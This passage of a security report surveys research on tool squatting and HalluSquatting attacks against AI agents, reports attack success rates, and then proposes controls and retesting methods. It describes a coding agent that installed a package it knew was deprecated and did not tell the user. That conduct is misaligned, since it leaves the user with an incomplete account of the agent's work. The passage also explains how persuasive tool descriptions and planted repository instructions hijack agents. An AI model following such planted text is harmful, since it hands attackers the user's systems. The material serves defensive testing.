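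In *Spoofing the Toolbox*, Dai, Sun and Tao (2026) set out to attract calls to a malicious tool with a description that doesn't look suspicious. Their attacker can't see the target agent, its users' requests or its list of tools, so the attacker practises on a substitute. One model rewrites a genuine tool's description for the malicious tool, and a second model chooses between that tool and others. The first model keeps rewriting until the second chooses the malicious tool and the description reads as naturally as the original.

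The researchers measured how often an agent chose the malicious tool over the genuine one it imitated. With ten tools to choose from, Llama 3.3 70B, the model used in rewriting the malicious tools' descriptions, did so about 88% of the time on both sets of test tasks. With 20 tools, the rate was about 80%. The descriptions also worked on models that had played no part in the rewriting, averaging 81.9% across four models. GPT-5 chose the malicious tool 92.1% of the time on one set of tasks and 90.1% on the other.

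These rates need a baseline, because an agent with two equally suitable tools has to choose one of them. If it had no preference, it would pick the malicious copy half of the times it chose a suitable tool. In the paper's example, a model that nobody is attacking picks the right tool from ten 81.7% of the time, and half of that is about 41%. The average rate of 81.9% is about twice as high, so the rewritten descriptions probably had a large effect.

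Two earlier methods look much weaker by the same standard. One, which rewrites descriptions in the style of advertising, averaged 39.3% on the same four models. The other, which inserts an instruction marked as important, averaged 47.6%. Both rates are close to what an agent with no preference between the tools would produce, since half of its correct choices would go to a copy anyway. This rough baseline doesn't prove that the methods had no effect, because models can have strong preferences between similar tools, but it makes a 40% success rate less alarming than it sounds.

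Dai and colleagues also tested one malicious tool against three genuine tools that could handle the same request. The agent chose the malicious tool 75.9% of the time, compared with 25% if it had chosen evenly among the four. With three malicious tools and one genuine tool, it chose a malicious one 95.0% of the time, but an even split would already have produced 75%. The 75.9% rate is more striking because it is much further above an even split.

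People found the rewritten description about as suspicious as the genuine one. Participants ranked a genuine description and five malicious ones from 1 (most suspicious) to 6 (least). The genuine description had an average rank of 4.03 and the rewritten one 4.00. Someone asked to approve a call would probably learn little from reading such a description, even carefully. The provider's name would be more useful, if the approval screen showed it.

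### Where the studies agree

The studies that used language models all found that a tool's own text can lead an agent to call it. Hidden instructions can increase the effect, but aren't always necessary. The rewritten descriptions in Dai and colleagues' study read like ordinary ones, so a test that looks only for suspicious commands would miss them.

GPT-5 called the boastful lookalike at least 86% of the time in one study and chose the tool with the rewritten description at least 90% of the time in another. Both results suggest that a model can be good at ignoring harmful commands and still be easily persuaded about which tool to use. A company can't infer from a model's good score on prompt injection that it will resist squatting.

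There is less agreement about which models are safest. In the WebMCP study, Gemini 2.5 Flash was the least likely to call tools with plausible names but the most likely to call tools with very long descriptions padded with compliance language, which it called in 72% of runs. Claude Opus 4.6 never called a tool with such a description, but called half of those with plausible names. Switching models could replace one weakness with another, so the exercise has to use the model the company runs.

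The percentages can't be combined into a general rate of squatting because even a model with no preference among tools would score differently in each study. The 14.62% average for similar names in *MCP Security Bench (MSB)* requires the agent to call the lookalike and then follow its instructions. The WebMCP study's 39% counts calls to an unneeded tool. ToolTweak's results are shares of calls among five equivalent tools, while those in *Spoofing the Toolbox* come from agents choosing between a genuine tool and a copy, with other tools present.

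In all of these experiments, the lookalike was already on the list that the model received. An agent with thousands of tools may first search an index and show the model only the closest matches, as several of the systems that Sneh and colleagues describe do. A squatter must then appear in the search results before the model can choose it. If lookalikes fill those results, the genuine tool may never reach the model. A red team testing such an agent should record the search results for each request so that it doesn't blame the model for a search error.

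### Do server-name prefixes solve the problem?

One objection to this research is that careful clients already prevent name collisions by adding the server prefixes that the MCP specification suggests. The furniture maker's client would then list `finance.pay_invoice` and `timber.pay_invoice` instead of two tools named `pay_invoice`.

Adding the server's label to each tool name is a good fix for the problem in the payment experiment. If the model calls `finance.pay_invoice`, the name identifies the server, so the order of the list no longer matters. The logs also become easier to read, because each call includes the server's label. A company whose client resolves identical names by list order should probably make this change before trying anything more elaborate.

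The protection depends on who chooses the label. If the company assigns it, the timber supplier's server can't call itself `finance`. If the client relies on self-declared names, against the specification's advice, both tools may become `finance.pay_invoice` and their names will collide as before. A label assigned by the company can still be wrong. If somebody connected a lookalike server believing it was genuine, the client will put the name of the impersonated company in front of the impostor's tools.

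Even when tools are correctly labelled with their server's name, the model still has to choose between them. In *MCP Security Bench (MSB)*, the lookalike and the genuine tool already had different names, so there was no collision for a prefix to resolve. `report_formatter` in the WebMCP study didn't match any legitimate tool. The descriptions that Dai and colleagues rewrote would still be persuasive with a server's name in front of the tool. In all these cases, the mistake happens when the model chooses the tool, before the client correctly delivers the call.

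A prefix also can't separate two tools that come from the same place. The malicious script in the WebMCP study runs inside the genuine website, so labelling tools by website would give the real and false tools the same prefix. If a timber supplier adds a payment tool to its own server, the label `timber` is accurate, but the model still has to infer that the supplier shouldn't be handling payments. Provider binding would have the same limitation unless the client also restricted which provider may perform each kind of task.

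A prefix might still help the model choose the right tool. The prefix in `finance.pay_invoice`, for example, suggests the right provider for a payment. None of the experiments described here compared the same tools with and without a prefix, so the size of any benefit is unknown. A prefix could also mislead the model, for example if the attacker's server had a more official-sounding label than the genuine one.

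The furniture maker can test this in its own copy of the assistant by running the same payment requests with no prefix, with company-assigned labels as prefixes, and with the servers' declared names as prefixes. In the last case, the decoy's server would declare the finance server's name. If company-assigned labels end the misrouted calls but the model still requests the decoy's tool as often as before, the prefix has fixed only the resolver.

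## What happens when an agent looks for a tool to install?

When a developer tells a coding agent to "set up a GitHub connector" without giving the exact package name, the agent has to find the package itself. It may recall a name from its training data, search for one or copy one from documentation. Any of these methods can lead it to a name nobody has registered, a package its owner has abandoned, or a lookalike of the real package. In the experiments with rival payment tools, the squatter's tool was already on the agent's list, but here the squatter only has to own the name the agent comes up with.

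### Harmless packages as a test

Security researchers tested this weakness well before agents existed by registering names and counting installations. Nikolai Tschacher did so in 2016 with misspelled package names, and Alex Birsan in 2021 with names that companies used for internal packages. In those experiments, a person or ordinary software made the mistake. Language models added another source of wrong names, and Spracklen and colleagues measured how often models that write code refer to packages that don't exist.

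Official documentation can contain unclaimed names too. Eriksen, who writes for the security company Aikido, reports that the company registered 128 unclaimed npm names that appeared in official instructions. The names collected 121,000 downloads in seven months, or about 135 per name per month. The count doesn't show how many of these came from agents.

### Names from a model's memory

A GitHub address consists of an owner and a repository name, and people tend to remember only the repository name. *Beware of Agentic Botnets* (Spira, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) studies what happens when a user leaves out the owner. Its main example is librepods, a project that supports AirPods on non-Apple devices. The project belongs to a user called kavishdevar, but a model that has never seen it has to guess the owner, and often guesses librepods. Nobody had registered that username when the study began.

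The paper's name for the attack is HalluSquatting. The attacker works out which wrong addresses models produce most often and registers them in advance. To predict the addresses, Spira and colleagues send a model the same request many times and calculate the share of its answers that contain each address. They then average the shares across M models, so that every model has equal weight:

score(c) = (s₁(c) + s₂(c) + … + s_M(c)) / M,

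where s₁(c) is the share of the first model's answers that contained address c, and so on. For librepods, the project's own name appeared as the owner in 76% to 87% of answers from two Gemini and two GPT models, 16% from Claude Sonnet 4.5 and hardly any from Claude Opus 4.5. The score was 57%. The average hides a large difference, since an attacker with that username would catch most requests to the first four models and almost none to Opus.

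For a broader test, the researchers chose ten repositories that were created in 2025 and popular at the time of the study, and five well-known ones from 2013 to 2018. They asked six models 100 times each for the command to copy each repository. On average, the models named the wrong owner in 92.4% of answers about the recent repositories and 0.9% of answers about the older ones. In 53 of the 60 pairings of a model with a recent repository, the model never named the right owner.

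The two groups differ in popularity as well as age. The old repositories each had more than 180,000 GitHub stars, while most of the recent ones had fewer than 30,000. But the few recent projects that models got right dated from before the end of those models' training data, which supports the researchers' view that the models had never seen the others. A newer model would probably know these ten projects but guess wrongly about projects created this month.

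A squatter can exploit a wrong owner name only if nobody has registered it. In many answers, the model named a real GitHub user unrelated to the project. Opus 4.5, for example, always placed a project called vibe-kanban under Anthropic's own account, which nobody else can claim. Of the 6,000 answers about recent projects, 27% contained an address that an attacker could have registered, and the share for individual projects ranged from 2.8% to 58%. The 27% figure is therefore a better summary of the squatting risk than 92.4%.

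Some names recurred often enough to be worth registering. For five of the ten recent projects, the highest-scoring address was available, and for the other five, an available address ranked in the top ten. The pattern in the librepods example was the easiest to exploit, because anyone can predict the address from the project's name without querying a model.

Models invent web addresses as well. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, calls registering such addresses "phantom squatting". In one of its scenarios, a coding assistant produces a plausible but unregistered address for a benefits portal.

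### What a web search changes

The models in the first test had no search tool. Spira and colleagues then sent similar requests through Cursor CLI and Gemini CLI, two coding agents that run in a terminal and can look things up.

In one set of 1,500 runs, Cursor CLI received requests for five projects, worded in several ways. Of the addresses it produced, 93.4% were correct when it searched the web first, while 99.1% were wrong when it didn't. The agent chose when to search, so the runs weren't randomly assigned to the two groups. Even so, the gap is too large for differences between the requests to explain much of it, and a model has no good way to know who owns a project newer than its training data.

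Whether the agent searched depended on both the model and the wording of the request. When asked to "clone librepods", Gemini 3 Flash searched in 94% of runs, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did. When asked to print a command for cloning it, Sonnet searched in 80% of runs and Gemini in 10%. Two red teams that each tested only one of these wordings could therefore reach opposite conclusions about which model is safer.

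How often an agent searches also depends on the application. Gemini CLI searched in about 15% of its 500 runs on the recent projects, and 26% of its runs ended at an address that an attacker could have registered. An older version of Cursor CLI, running Gemini 3 Flash, searched for librepods in 5% to 15% of runs. Three months later, the new version searched in 95% of runs when the request was just to clone the project. A company can't assume that an earlier result still holds after an update to the agent.

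Searching didn't help much with a project called antigravity-manager. When given the plain request to clone the project, Gemini 3 Flash searched every time and still chose the wrong address in 55% of runs. Spira and colleagues attribute this to a name collision that the search couldn't resolve.

### From a wrong name to a planted copy

The researchers registered the wrong librepods address, put a copy of the project there and asked six coding assistants to clone librepods. They also tested whether an assistant that fetched the copy would follow hostile instructions in the copy's files.

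| Assistant | Model | Fetched the planted copy | Then carried out the planted instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 7 of 20 | 5 |
| Cursor | GPT-5.2 Codex | 7 of 20 | 4 |
| Cursor CLI | Grok Code | 17 of 20 | 6 |
| Gemini CLI, version 0.24.5 | Gemini 2.5 | 10 of 20 | 4 |
| Gemini CLI, version 0.25.0 | Gemini 2.5 | 10 of 20 | 7 |
| Windsurf | SWE-1.5 | 20 of 20 | 13 |
| Copilot Chat | GPT-4.1 | 7 of 20 | 7 |
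| Cline | KAT-Coder-Pro V1 | 11 of 20 | 9 |

These assistants fetched the copy in 35% to 100% of trials. They both fetched it and followed the instructions in 20% to 65% of trials, which the paper reports as the success rate. Fetching a repository only copies files, so nothing runs until a person or the agent starts it. Gemini CLI and Cline sometimes read the project's introductory file and acted on it without another request, while Cursor, Windsurf and Copilot Chat needed an innocent follow-up question, such as how to run the project.

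A result of 7 in 20 trials has a Wilson interval of about 18% to 57%, so the table can't be used to rank most of the assistants. Each assistant was also paired with a different model. The librepods project was an unusually easy target. Its most common wrong address scored 57%, while the highest score among the ten other recent projects was 35%.

### Skills with two names

ClawHub, the marketplace for OpenClaw skills, gives every skill a display name for people and a separate identifier for software. Users ask for a skill by its display name, and the agent has to find the matching identifier. The agent can get this wrong even when the user has copied the name correctly.

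Spira and colleagues found that agents often dropped a word from the tool's name. They asked OpenClaw to install "skill vetter", then the second most downloaded skill on ClawHub, ten times with each of four models. OpenClaw never chose the correct identifier, `skill-vetter`. In 38 of the 40 trials it chose `vetter`, which was still available to register, and in the other two it chose an existing lookalike called `skill-vetter-v2`.

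ClawHub's installation guide for agents seems to have contributed to the error. The guide repeats the word "skill" throughout, and the researchers think the models learned to treat it as filler. When the researchers asked six chat models for the installation command without giving them the guide, none produced `vetter`, though the models invented other sources for the skill.

In a test of 14 skills with Claude Sonnet 4.6, OpenClaw chose an identifier that was available to register in 127 of 140 trials, or 91%. The researchers had picked these skills because their names contained a word that agents tend to drop or because their display names differed from their identifiers, so the 91% can't be applied to ClawHub's whole catalogue of more than 56,000 skills. Two related assistants, ZeroClaw and NanoClaw, made the same kind of mistake with three of the skills in 58 of 60 trials.

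Search was less protective on ClawHub than on GitHub. Three of the 14 skills had Chinese documentation, and none of those three appeared in ClawHub's first ten results when the researchers searched for its English display name. The top result each time was the copy they had planted, with a relevance score more than twice that of the next entry. ClawHub ranks skills partly by their publishers' own descriptions, so a squatter can improve a lookalike's position. An instruction to "always search first" would help an agent only if the search returned evidence of who owns the skill.

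A wrong skill can also remain installed after the agent finishes the request that led to it. Li and colleagues point out that a skill keeps its authority after a single approval, so it may read files or open a connection without another prompt to the user.

### How the researchers limited harm

Most of the HalluSquatting study required no registration. The models only had to print an address, and for the two terminal agents the researchers logged the command each agent issued. When the researchers published something, they used a copy of the genuine skill or project, so a stranger who installed it by mistake would get working software. They kept the repository private between sessions and later deleted it, and they removed the skills when the study ended. An ethics board at their institution approved the plan in advance.

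The paper contradicts itself on an important safeguard. According to its ethics section, the researchers added hostile instructions only to files already downloaded to their own machine. But according to its account of the librepods experiment, they briefly put those instructions in the registered repository. If so, anyone who cloned the repository during those periods could have received them. The limitations section describes the public repository as benign, which favours the first account.

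Deleting the researchers' test copies protects people from those copies but may leave the names available to attackers. The paper lists the skill identifiers it tested, and a reader could register the same ones unless ClawHub blocks them.

The researchers also reported the problem to the companies involved, most of which said it wasn't their responsibility. GitHub replied that registering an available name is expected behaviour and attributed the risk to the agents. Anthropic said the responsibility lay with the third-party applications, and OpenClaw said it lay with the trusted person who installs the skill. Google filed a bug, and Cline said it would consider warnings. A company that finds this weakness in its own agent can't assume the supplier will fix it.

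ClawHub accepted that invented identifiers are a risk but objected that registering one isn't enough for an attack, because it scans skills and blocks malicious releases. The study's public copies were benign, so they didn't test ClawHub's malware checks and can't settle the objection.

### Abandoned servers without a squatter

An agent can pick the wrong package from memory even when nobody is trying to deceive it. Help Net Security reports that in sessions Glow Labs examined, coding agents installed or suggested MCP servers that their maintainers had abandoned. One agent, for example, chose an old reference server from Anthropic instead of the MCP server that GitHub itself runs. According to its archive notice, the old server will get no more security updates.

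Glow Labs believes that the agent took the name from its training data in 98% of these sessions. In the other 2%, the user had asked for the old package. The study included only sessions in which an agent installed or suggested an abandoned server, so the figure doesn't show how often agents make this mistake. The abandoned packages have had more than 17.3 million npm downloads since July 2025, but that total, like Aikido's count, doesn't separate downloads by agents from other downloads.

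In one session, the agent checked the package on npm and saw a notice that it was deprecated, meaning its owner advises against using it. The agent installed it anyway and didn't tell the user.

These packages still have their original owners, so a stranger can't simply claim the names. The danger is in the old code of the abandoned servers, where Glow Labs found four serious flaws. The worst was in a server that lets an agent control a web browser. Hidden instructions on a web page could lead the agent to run any command on the machine. A publisher check would pass such a server because its publisher is who it claims to be.

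### Documentation written for agents

Many software companies now publish an `llms.txt` file. Common Crawl, a non-profit that archives the web, describes it as a small map of a site for language models. The file may include installation commands. Users rarely open it, so an outdated command can stay there long after someone corrects the ordinary pages.

In August 2026, news outlets reported a study of these files by an Israeli start-up, named as Pandex in Tom's Hardware's *Researchers easily trick Fortune-500 companies' AI agents into running arbitrary code*. According to the press account quoted by Schneier (2026) in *AI Coding Agents Are Installing Unknown/Untrusted Code on Corporate Networks*, the researchers scanned 6,214 domains of defence contractors, Fortune 500 companies and large technology firms. They found 8,265 files, of which 120, each on a different site (about 2% of the domains),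 referred to at least one package or domain that nobody had registered. Tom's Hardware gives 8,565 files, probably a slip or a different count, but this hardly affects the result.

TechRadar's *Top AI tools including Claude, Codex, and Hermes installed suspicious code* lists several ways an unregistered name can get into such a file, including copying errors, renamed packages and unchecked documentation written by a language model.

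A command can also be safe for some users and dangerous for others. *Ошибки в llms.txt вынуждают Claude, Codex и Hermes запускать чужой код* (2026), an article in the Russian security magazine Хакер, describes a case at Clerk, which sells login software. Clerk's file contained a command to run a small repair program that came with one of Clerk's own packages. The command was safe for anyone who had that package, but for anyone else it could fetch a separate npm package with the same name as the program. Clerk had never registered that name, and an unknown attacker had used it to publish malware. Clerk corrected the file after the researchers warned it.

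The Clerk case is the only one in these accounts where a real attacker had already claimed a name from such a file. It shows that attackers know about the opportunity, but not that anyone installed the malware.

The researchers registered a handful of the unclaimed names and published packages that contacted their server when run. The first contact came four minutes after publication, according to Tom's Hardware. Within an hour, one came from a Fortune 500 company, and a few dozen more followed from other large companies and from start-ups.

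### Who or what installed the packages?

Contact from a company's network shows that the package ran there, but a person, an agent or an automatic scanner could have run it. A malware scanner was one of the systems that ran Claude Mythos 5's package. The earliest contacts are the weakest evidence of agent activity, because a scanner is likely to react to a new package within minutes.

The Pandex packages also recorded which programs had started the installation. An installation that traces back to a coding agent is unlikely to have come from a scanner. The records linked installations to Claude, OpenAI's Codex and Hermes, an agent from Nous Research. This is good evidence that agents on machines outside the laboratory installed the packages. But the press accounts don't state what share of the contacts came from agents, or whether the first Fortune 500 contact did, so "a few dozen" is an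 upper limit on the number of agent installations they describe.

A record of programs also doesn't show where the agent found the name. It might have read `llms.txt`, copied the same command from an ordinary web page, or recalled it from training. Ahrefs' *97% of llms.txt Files Never Get Read (137,000 Sites Analyzed)* gives some reason to doubt that the agent read the file, since the company sells website analytics and could check server logs across many sites. But the sample covers the web in general, and a coding agent building with a company's software has more reason to open the file than a visitor to an average site.

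Pandex also ran its own tests, which isolate the cause more clearly. The researchers asked agents to build and run a project with a vendor's software, using all of the vendor's documentation. They didn't mention `llms.txt` or give a link. Tom's Hardware reports that the models it calls GPT-5 Luna and Sol ran the planted package at least 90% of the time, while Claude Opus 4.8, at medium effort, ran it 30% of the time. The article doesn't give the number of trials, so the size of the gap is uncertain. Asking for "all" of the documentation also encourages an agent to read files it might otherwise skip. These percentages cover responses to one request and can't be combined with the contacts from companies, because nobody knows how many agents at those companies saw the command and ignored it.

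### What public registration adds

Laboratory tests can measure how often an agent chooses the wrong package name, but they can't show whether employees make requests that lead to that mistake, or whether a company's defences would stop the installation. The Pandex contacts show that on at least some corporate machines, an agent had permission to install an unknown package, the package ran, and the network let it contact an outside server. The installation looks like a developer's normal work to security software because a trusted program is downloading from a trusted registry.

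The people who ran those machines never agreed to the test, and the chain of programs that started an installation can reveal something about how a company works. But the researchers needed this information to tell agents from people and scanners. Aikido's download count reveals less about each machine, but it gives almost no information about who installed the packages. Identifying installers more accurately therefore tends to require collecting more data from people who haven't consented.

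The best argument for registering an unclaimed name is that an attacker can't take it while a researcher holds it. Somebody had already taken the name at Clerk. But an empty package would hold a name just as well, so this argument doesn't justify including code that reports back. A study that only needs to know whether an agent was involved could record a yes or no instead of the full chain of programs. Identifying Fortune 500 companies required more information, and the extra publicity may not have justified collecting it.

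A company that wants to test its own agents can avoid most of these problems by recording the names without registering them, as in the first part of the HalluSquatting study. The furniture maker could ask its coding agent for twenty recent projects and MCP servers, using several wordings for each, and block every installation. For each request, the company would log the name the agent chose, whether the agent searched, and what the search returned. It could then look up who owns each name. To test what happens after installation as well, the company can place harmless packages under the unregistered names in its private copy of the registry.

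## How do findings become controls, and how are the controls retested?

An exercise gives the security team logs and percentages, but someone else usually has to fix the problems. The Cloud Security Alliance guide doesn't cover remediation, so the team needs its own way to hand over each problem and check the fix.

### Writing a finding that someone can fix

A finding needs the rule that the agent broke, the stage that failed, the cause, one owner and a test that the fix must pass. The furniture maker's team could write up its 30 calls to the decoy like this:

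| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Broken rule | Only the finance department's server may receive a payment request |
| Evidence | In 30 of 200 trials, the assistant called `pay_supplier_invoice` on the imitation timber server, and 24 of those calls contained a canary |
| Stage that failed | Selection. The client delivered every call to the server that the model had chosen |
| Cause | The client accepts a payment tool from any connected server |
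| Owner | The developer who maintains the assistant's client |
| Test that must pass | In 200 trials with new decoy names, no payment call reaches another server, the assistant pays at least 90% of invoices correctly, and the supplier's price and delivery tools still work |

"The model was fooled" would be a poor entry for the cause because it leaves the developer little to do except reword the prompt. The team can check a proposed cause by asking whether the failure would still have happened without it. If the two tools had shared a name and the model had asked for the right one, the failed stage would have been routing and the cause the resolver.

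The same trials can produce several findings. Only 6 of the 30 calls raised an alert, and whoever runs the monitoring has to deal with that, since changing the client won't improve the alerts. The team should agree on each pass mark before the repair starts, because afterwards it is tempting to accept whatever the fix achieved.

### Matching controls to causes

| Cause | Control | What the control can't stop |
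|---|---|---|
| The client can't tell two identical names apart | Provider binding | Misuse by a provider that the company has approved |
| A person or agent installs a lookalike | Approved lists and verified namespaces | An impostor with a verified account of its own, or an approved server that later turns malicious |
| A setting, document or model refers to an unclaimed name | Reserved names and corrected documentation | Other names that models invent, and old copies of the document |
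| A tool changes after approval | Version pinning | Malware already in the pinned version, or changes on the publisher's own machines |
| A wrong call exposes more than the task needs | Narrow, short-lived credentials | Loss of the data in the call itself |

The client enforces provider binding. When the company approves a server, it assigns an identifier and records something an impostor can't easily copy, such as a cryptographic key or control of a web address. The client checks this whenever it connects, and it treats the identifier and the tool name together as the tool's full name. That would have stopped the misrouted payments in the experiment by Anbiaee and colleagues, where two tools had the same name and their order in the list determined which one was called.

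Binding alone wouldn't stop the timber supplier's server from offering a payment tool, so the client also needs a list of the tools each provider may offer. The supplier's list would contain its price and delivery tools, and the client would block any other tool until somebody approved it.

A company's client may not already do this. *Toward Understanding Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol Ecosystem* (2025) found that hosts ran whatever tool and parameters the model returned, without verifying them. The July 2026 revision of MCP makes it easier to add a second check outside the client. According to Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026), requests sent over HTTP must now have headers that identify the method and the name. A company's network gateway could therefore refuse a call to a payment tool at any address except the finance server's, without reading the message. The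 gateway would not cover calls to servers that run on the same machine as the client.

An approved list protects against lookalike tools only while people use it. Staff who need a tool that isn't on the list must have a quick way to request it, or they will find a way around the list.

To fix an unclaimed name, the company corrects the setting or document that uses it, and someone makes sure a stranger can't take the name. *Slopsquatting for the common good*, a post on the Python community's forum, describes a volunteer effort to protect likely names made of `mcp-` and a noun before attackers notice them. One reply recommends asking the administrators of PyPI, the Python package registry, to prohibit the names instead. A prohibition is better where the registry will agree to it, because volunteers who hold a name have to look after it indefinitely. Neither approach covers every name a model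 might invent, so a company gets wider protection from an installer that accepts only approved packages.

Version pinning means installing one exact version and refusing any other until someone reviews it. A lockfile can record a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint that changes when the file changes. Bhardwaj describes MCPShield, a lockfile tool that stores hashes to detect tampering with MCP server configurations. Pinning would have delayed the harmful update to `postmark-mcp`, but a reviewer would still have had to notice that the update secretly copied each email. OX Security's first-version figure appears to mean that most malicious components are harmful from the start. If so, pinning them preserves the malware. Pinning also preserves old flaws, so a pinned tool needs a date for its next review.

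When a tool runs on a supplier's server, a company can fingerprint only the tool names, descriptions and inputs that the server sends. It can't pin the code, so the supplier can change what a tool does without changing the fingerprint.

Credentials with narrow permissions and short lifetimes limit the damage when other controls fail. A thief can do little with a token that can only look up timber prices, and has little time to use one that expires in five minutes. The new MCP revision also forbids clients from using client credentials issued by one authorization server (the service that handles logins) with another. None of this protects the bank account number in a payment call, because the assistant itself includes that number in the call.

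### The registry proposed by Narajala and colleagues

Narajala and colleagues propose a company registry that combines several of these controls. Its basic rule is that only tools and agents that an administrator has registered can take part.

For each tool, the administrator enters a name, description, address, version, owner and list of software dependencies. The tool registry stores this information, and agents search it to find tools. The agent registry gives every approved agent its own identifier, roles and list of permitted tools. An agent must prove its identity before searching, and the results include only tools it may be allowed to use. In the furniture maker's case, an unregistered payment tool would not appear in the purchasing assistant's results.

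A separate service checks each request to call a tool against access policies, so an agent that finds a tool doesn't automatically have permission to call it. The paper's sample policy lets analysts and one named agent use a text summariser, with a limit of 1,000 requests a day, restricted hours and a minimum trust score. If the policy allows the request, a credential service issues a short-lived credential for that tool and operation. This just-in-time provisioning means the agent holds no permanent password that a squatter could steal. A monitoring service records registrations, searches, refusals and credentials.

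The trust score is the component least suited to stopping a squatter. It depends on whether the tool is up to date, whether its dependencies have known flaws, how promptly the vendor fixes problems and whether anyone is exploiting the tool. These are reasonable measures of maintenance, but a squatter can build a lookalike from the latest components, and the lookalike might score higher than the older tool it imitates. A company that uses the score should first establish who provides the tool.

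Just-in-time credentials also depend on the tool, and Narajala and colleagues acknowledge that some tools may not support short-lived or narrowly scoped credentials. The paper's example of a temporary credential includes an API key fetched from secure storage, but an ordinary API key keeps working until someone cancels it.

The paper outlines a possible implementation of the registry but doesn't test it against attacks. It leaves simulated squatting attacks, red teaming and measurement of detection rates to future work. It lists the implementation of a measurable trust score among its contributions, but also leaves the score's formula and weights to future work. The design is plausible because it removes specific opportunities for squatting, but there is no measured evidence of how well it works.

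The proposed system also relies heavily on honest administrators. The paper lists this assumption under its limitations, although one of its worked examples involves a rogue administrator. Administrators can still register tools and edit policies. If a dishonest one did both for a false tool, every later check would treat the tool as legitimate, and the credential service would issue credentials for it.

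Narajala and colleagues mention review by two people as one way to approve entries, but don't require it. A company worried about its own staff should make it compulsory for policy changes as well as new tools, and keep the logs where neither reviewer can edit them. The reviewers could still collude or approve something carelessly, and Narajala and colleagues recognise this when they say that security depends on the administrator's diligence.

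To test the design, a red team can try to submit a decoy, approve it, and change a policy, all from one account. It can also alter the description on an approved server and check what text the model receives. The registry's verified description helps only if the client passes that copy to the model and ignores the server's new one. The team can also withdraw a tool's registration and check whether a credential issued a minute earlier still works.

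### What the official MCP registry checks

The official MCP Registry is a public directory that points to servers and packages hosted elsewhere. It was still in preview when its maintainers wrote the documentation cited here. Its main check is that the publisher controls the namespace, the part of a server's name that identifies the publisher. To publish as `io.github.alice/weather-server`, a person must log in to the GitHub account `alice`. According to the Model Context Protocol authentication guide, only an owner of a GitHub organisation, not an ordinary member, can publish under the organisation's name. A publisher can instead prove control of a web domain by placing a public key in the domain's records or in a file on its website.

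The registry also checks that the publisher controls the package behind the entry. Model Context Protocol's *MCP Registry Supported Package Types* explains that an npm package must contain the server's registry name, and a PyPI package must include it in its README. Without this check, anyone could list another developer's package as their own. A remote server has no package to inspect, so its address must be on the verified domain, according to the software company StackOne.

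These checks establish who controls an account or a domain, but not whether it belongs to the company a buyer has in mind. Someone who registers a lookalike domain does control it, so they can pass the checks and publish under it. Model Context Protocol's *The MCP Registry* lists namespace checks, limits on text fields and manual removal as its measures against spam, but no check for confusingly similar names. The furniture maker should therefore get the supplier's exact namespace from a contract or a known contact and put that on its approved list.

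The MCP Registry leaves security scanning to the package registries and the marketplaces that copy its data. Model Context Protocol's *The MCP Registry Moderation Policy* tells users to "assume minimal-to-no moderation". The maintainers remove malware and spam, including a server submitted repeatedly under different names. They don't remove a server for security flaws or for duplicating another server's function, so a lookalike without malware might well stay listed.

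Removing a server from the registry also may not immediately stop agents from installing it. The registry marks the server as deleted but normally keeps its details available, and marketplaces might collect updates only once an hour. A company that maintains its own copy of the registry has to act on the deleted mark. A red team can test the delay by marking a decoy server as deleted in a private copy of the registry and measuring how long the company's agents can still install it.

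Verification software can fail too. According to an advisory published by releasealert.dev, versions of the registry before 1.7.9 skipped the ownership check for container images, a type of software package, when the image's host was refusing requests because it had received too many. A publisher could then link an image they didn't control to their own namespace. The bug didn't let them publish under somebody else's namespace, and the maintainers have fixed it. But a similar bug in a company's client could make it accept a squatter's tool, so a retest should include a run with the verification service unavailable.

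The client has to do several checks itself. For MCPB packages, the registry stores a hash but doesn't compare it with the file, so the client has to do that before installation. The client also still has to tell identical tool names apart. The new revision recommends that servers identify themselves in each result, but that identity is self-declared too.

The Model Context Protocol specification lets a server show different tools to callers with different permissions. A reviewer who connects with an administrator's login may therefore see a different list than the purchasing assistant does. The team should repeat its inventory with the assistant's credentials.

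The furniture maker can't use the official registry for its finance server, because the registry accepts only public servers. The company would need a private registry, and the official registry's maintainers say their code isn't designed for self-hosting.

### Why a signature isn't enough

A publisher signs a package by computing its hash and processing that hash with a private key. The client computes the hash again and checks the signature with the matching public key. If the check succeeds, the package hasn't changed since someone with the private key signed it. The client can't tell from this check what the code does or whether the signer stole the key.

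A signature would therefore have done little against `postmark-mcp`. If its publisher had signed every version, the one that secretly copied users' emails would also have had a valid signature.

A skill can also pose a risk when its author means no harm. Koc and colleagues describe a skill for controlling Roku devices, written by a known OpenClaw maintainer. ClawHub's automated review labelled it suspicious because it could also receive commands through the messaging service Telegram and another local channel, without clear access control or adequate disclosure. Koc and colleagues attribute the problem to poor disclosure, not malice. A signature would have confirmed that the maintainer wrote the skill, but it would not have removed the extra control channels. At the time of the study, ClawHub had only proposed signing skills.

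Signatures are still worth requiring because they expose altered copies and give investigators a key to trace and revoke. The approval record should list the signature as evidence of origin, with a separate entry for what the reviewer learned about the tool's behaviour.

### Scanning is a control to test

The disagreement among ClawHub's three scanners matters to anyone who wants to block tools automatically. Koc and colleagues studied a snapshot of the marketplace from 31 May 2026, which contained 67,453 skills. VirusTotal, which combines many malware scanners, flagged 7.75% of them. A search for risky patterns in code and text flagged 6.57%. SkillSpector, an NVIDIA tool that assesses a skill's instructions and the authority it requests, flagged 48.71%.

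ClawHub's final review labelled 206 skills malicious. VirusTotal had flagged 150 of them and SkillSpector only 14. None of the three scanners had flagged 50 of the 206, and for those the review relied on other information, such as where the skill came from.

If a company blocked every skill that at least one scanner flags, on these figures it would reject 35,600 skills, more than half the marketplace, including 15,273 that the review classified as clean. It would still admit the 50 malicious skills that no scanner flagged. Blocking only the skills that VirusTotal flags would reject far fewer, but only about one in 35 of those rejected were labeled malicious. Requiring all three scanners to agree would block 468 skills and miss most of the malicious ones.

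These numbers measure agreement with ClawHub's own review, not accuracy. A language model, nearly always GPT-5.5, produced the labels, and people haven't checked them for this release. The model also saw the scanners' results, so the labels aren't independent of them. The researchers work for the OpenClaw Foundation and NVIDIA, but they present the results as a reason not to rely on any one scanner, including NVIDIA's.

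Bhardwaj's SkillFortify takes a stricter approach and tries to prove that a skill can't use more access than it declares. On a benchmark of 540 skills, half of them malicious, it flagged no harmless skills. Its F1 score, which combines precision with the share of malicious skills caught, was 96.15%. Together, these results imply that it caught 250 of the 270 malicious skills. Bhardwaj built both the tool and the benchmark. Even a perfect proof might not stop a squatter, because a fake payment tool can openly declare that it handles payments and needs internet access.

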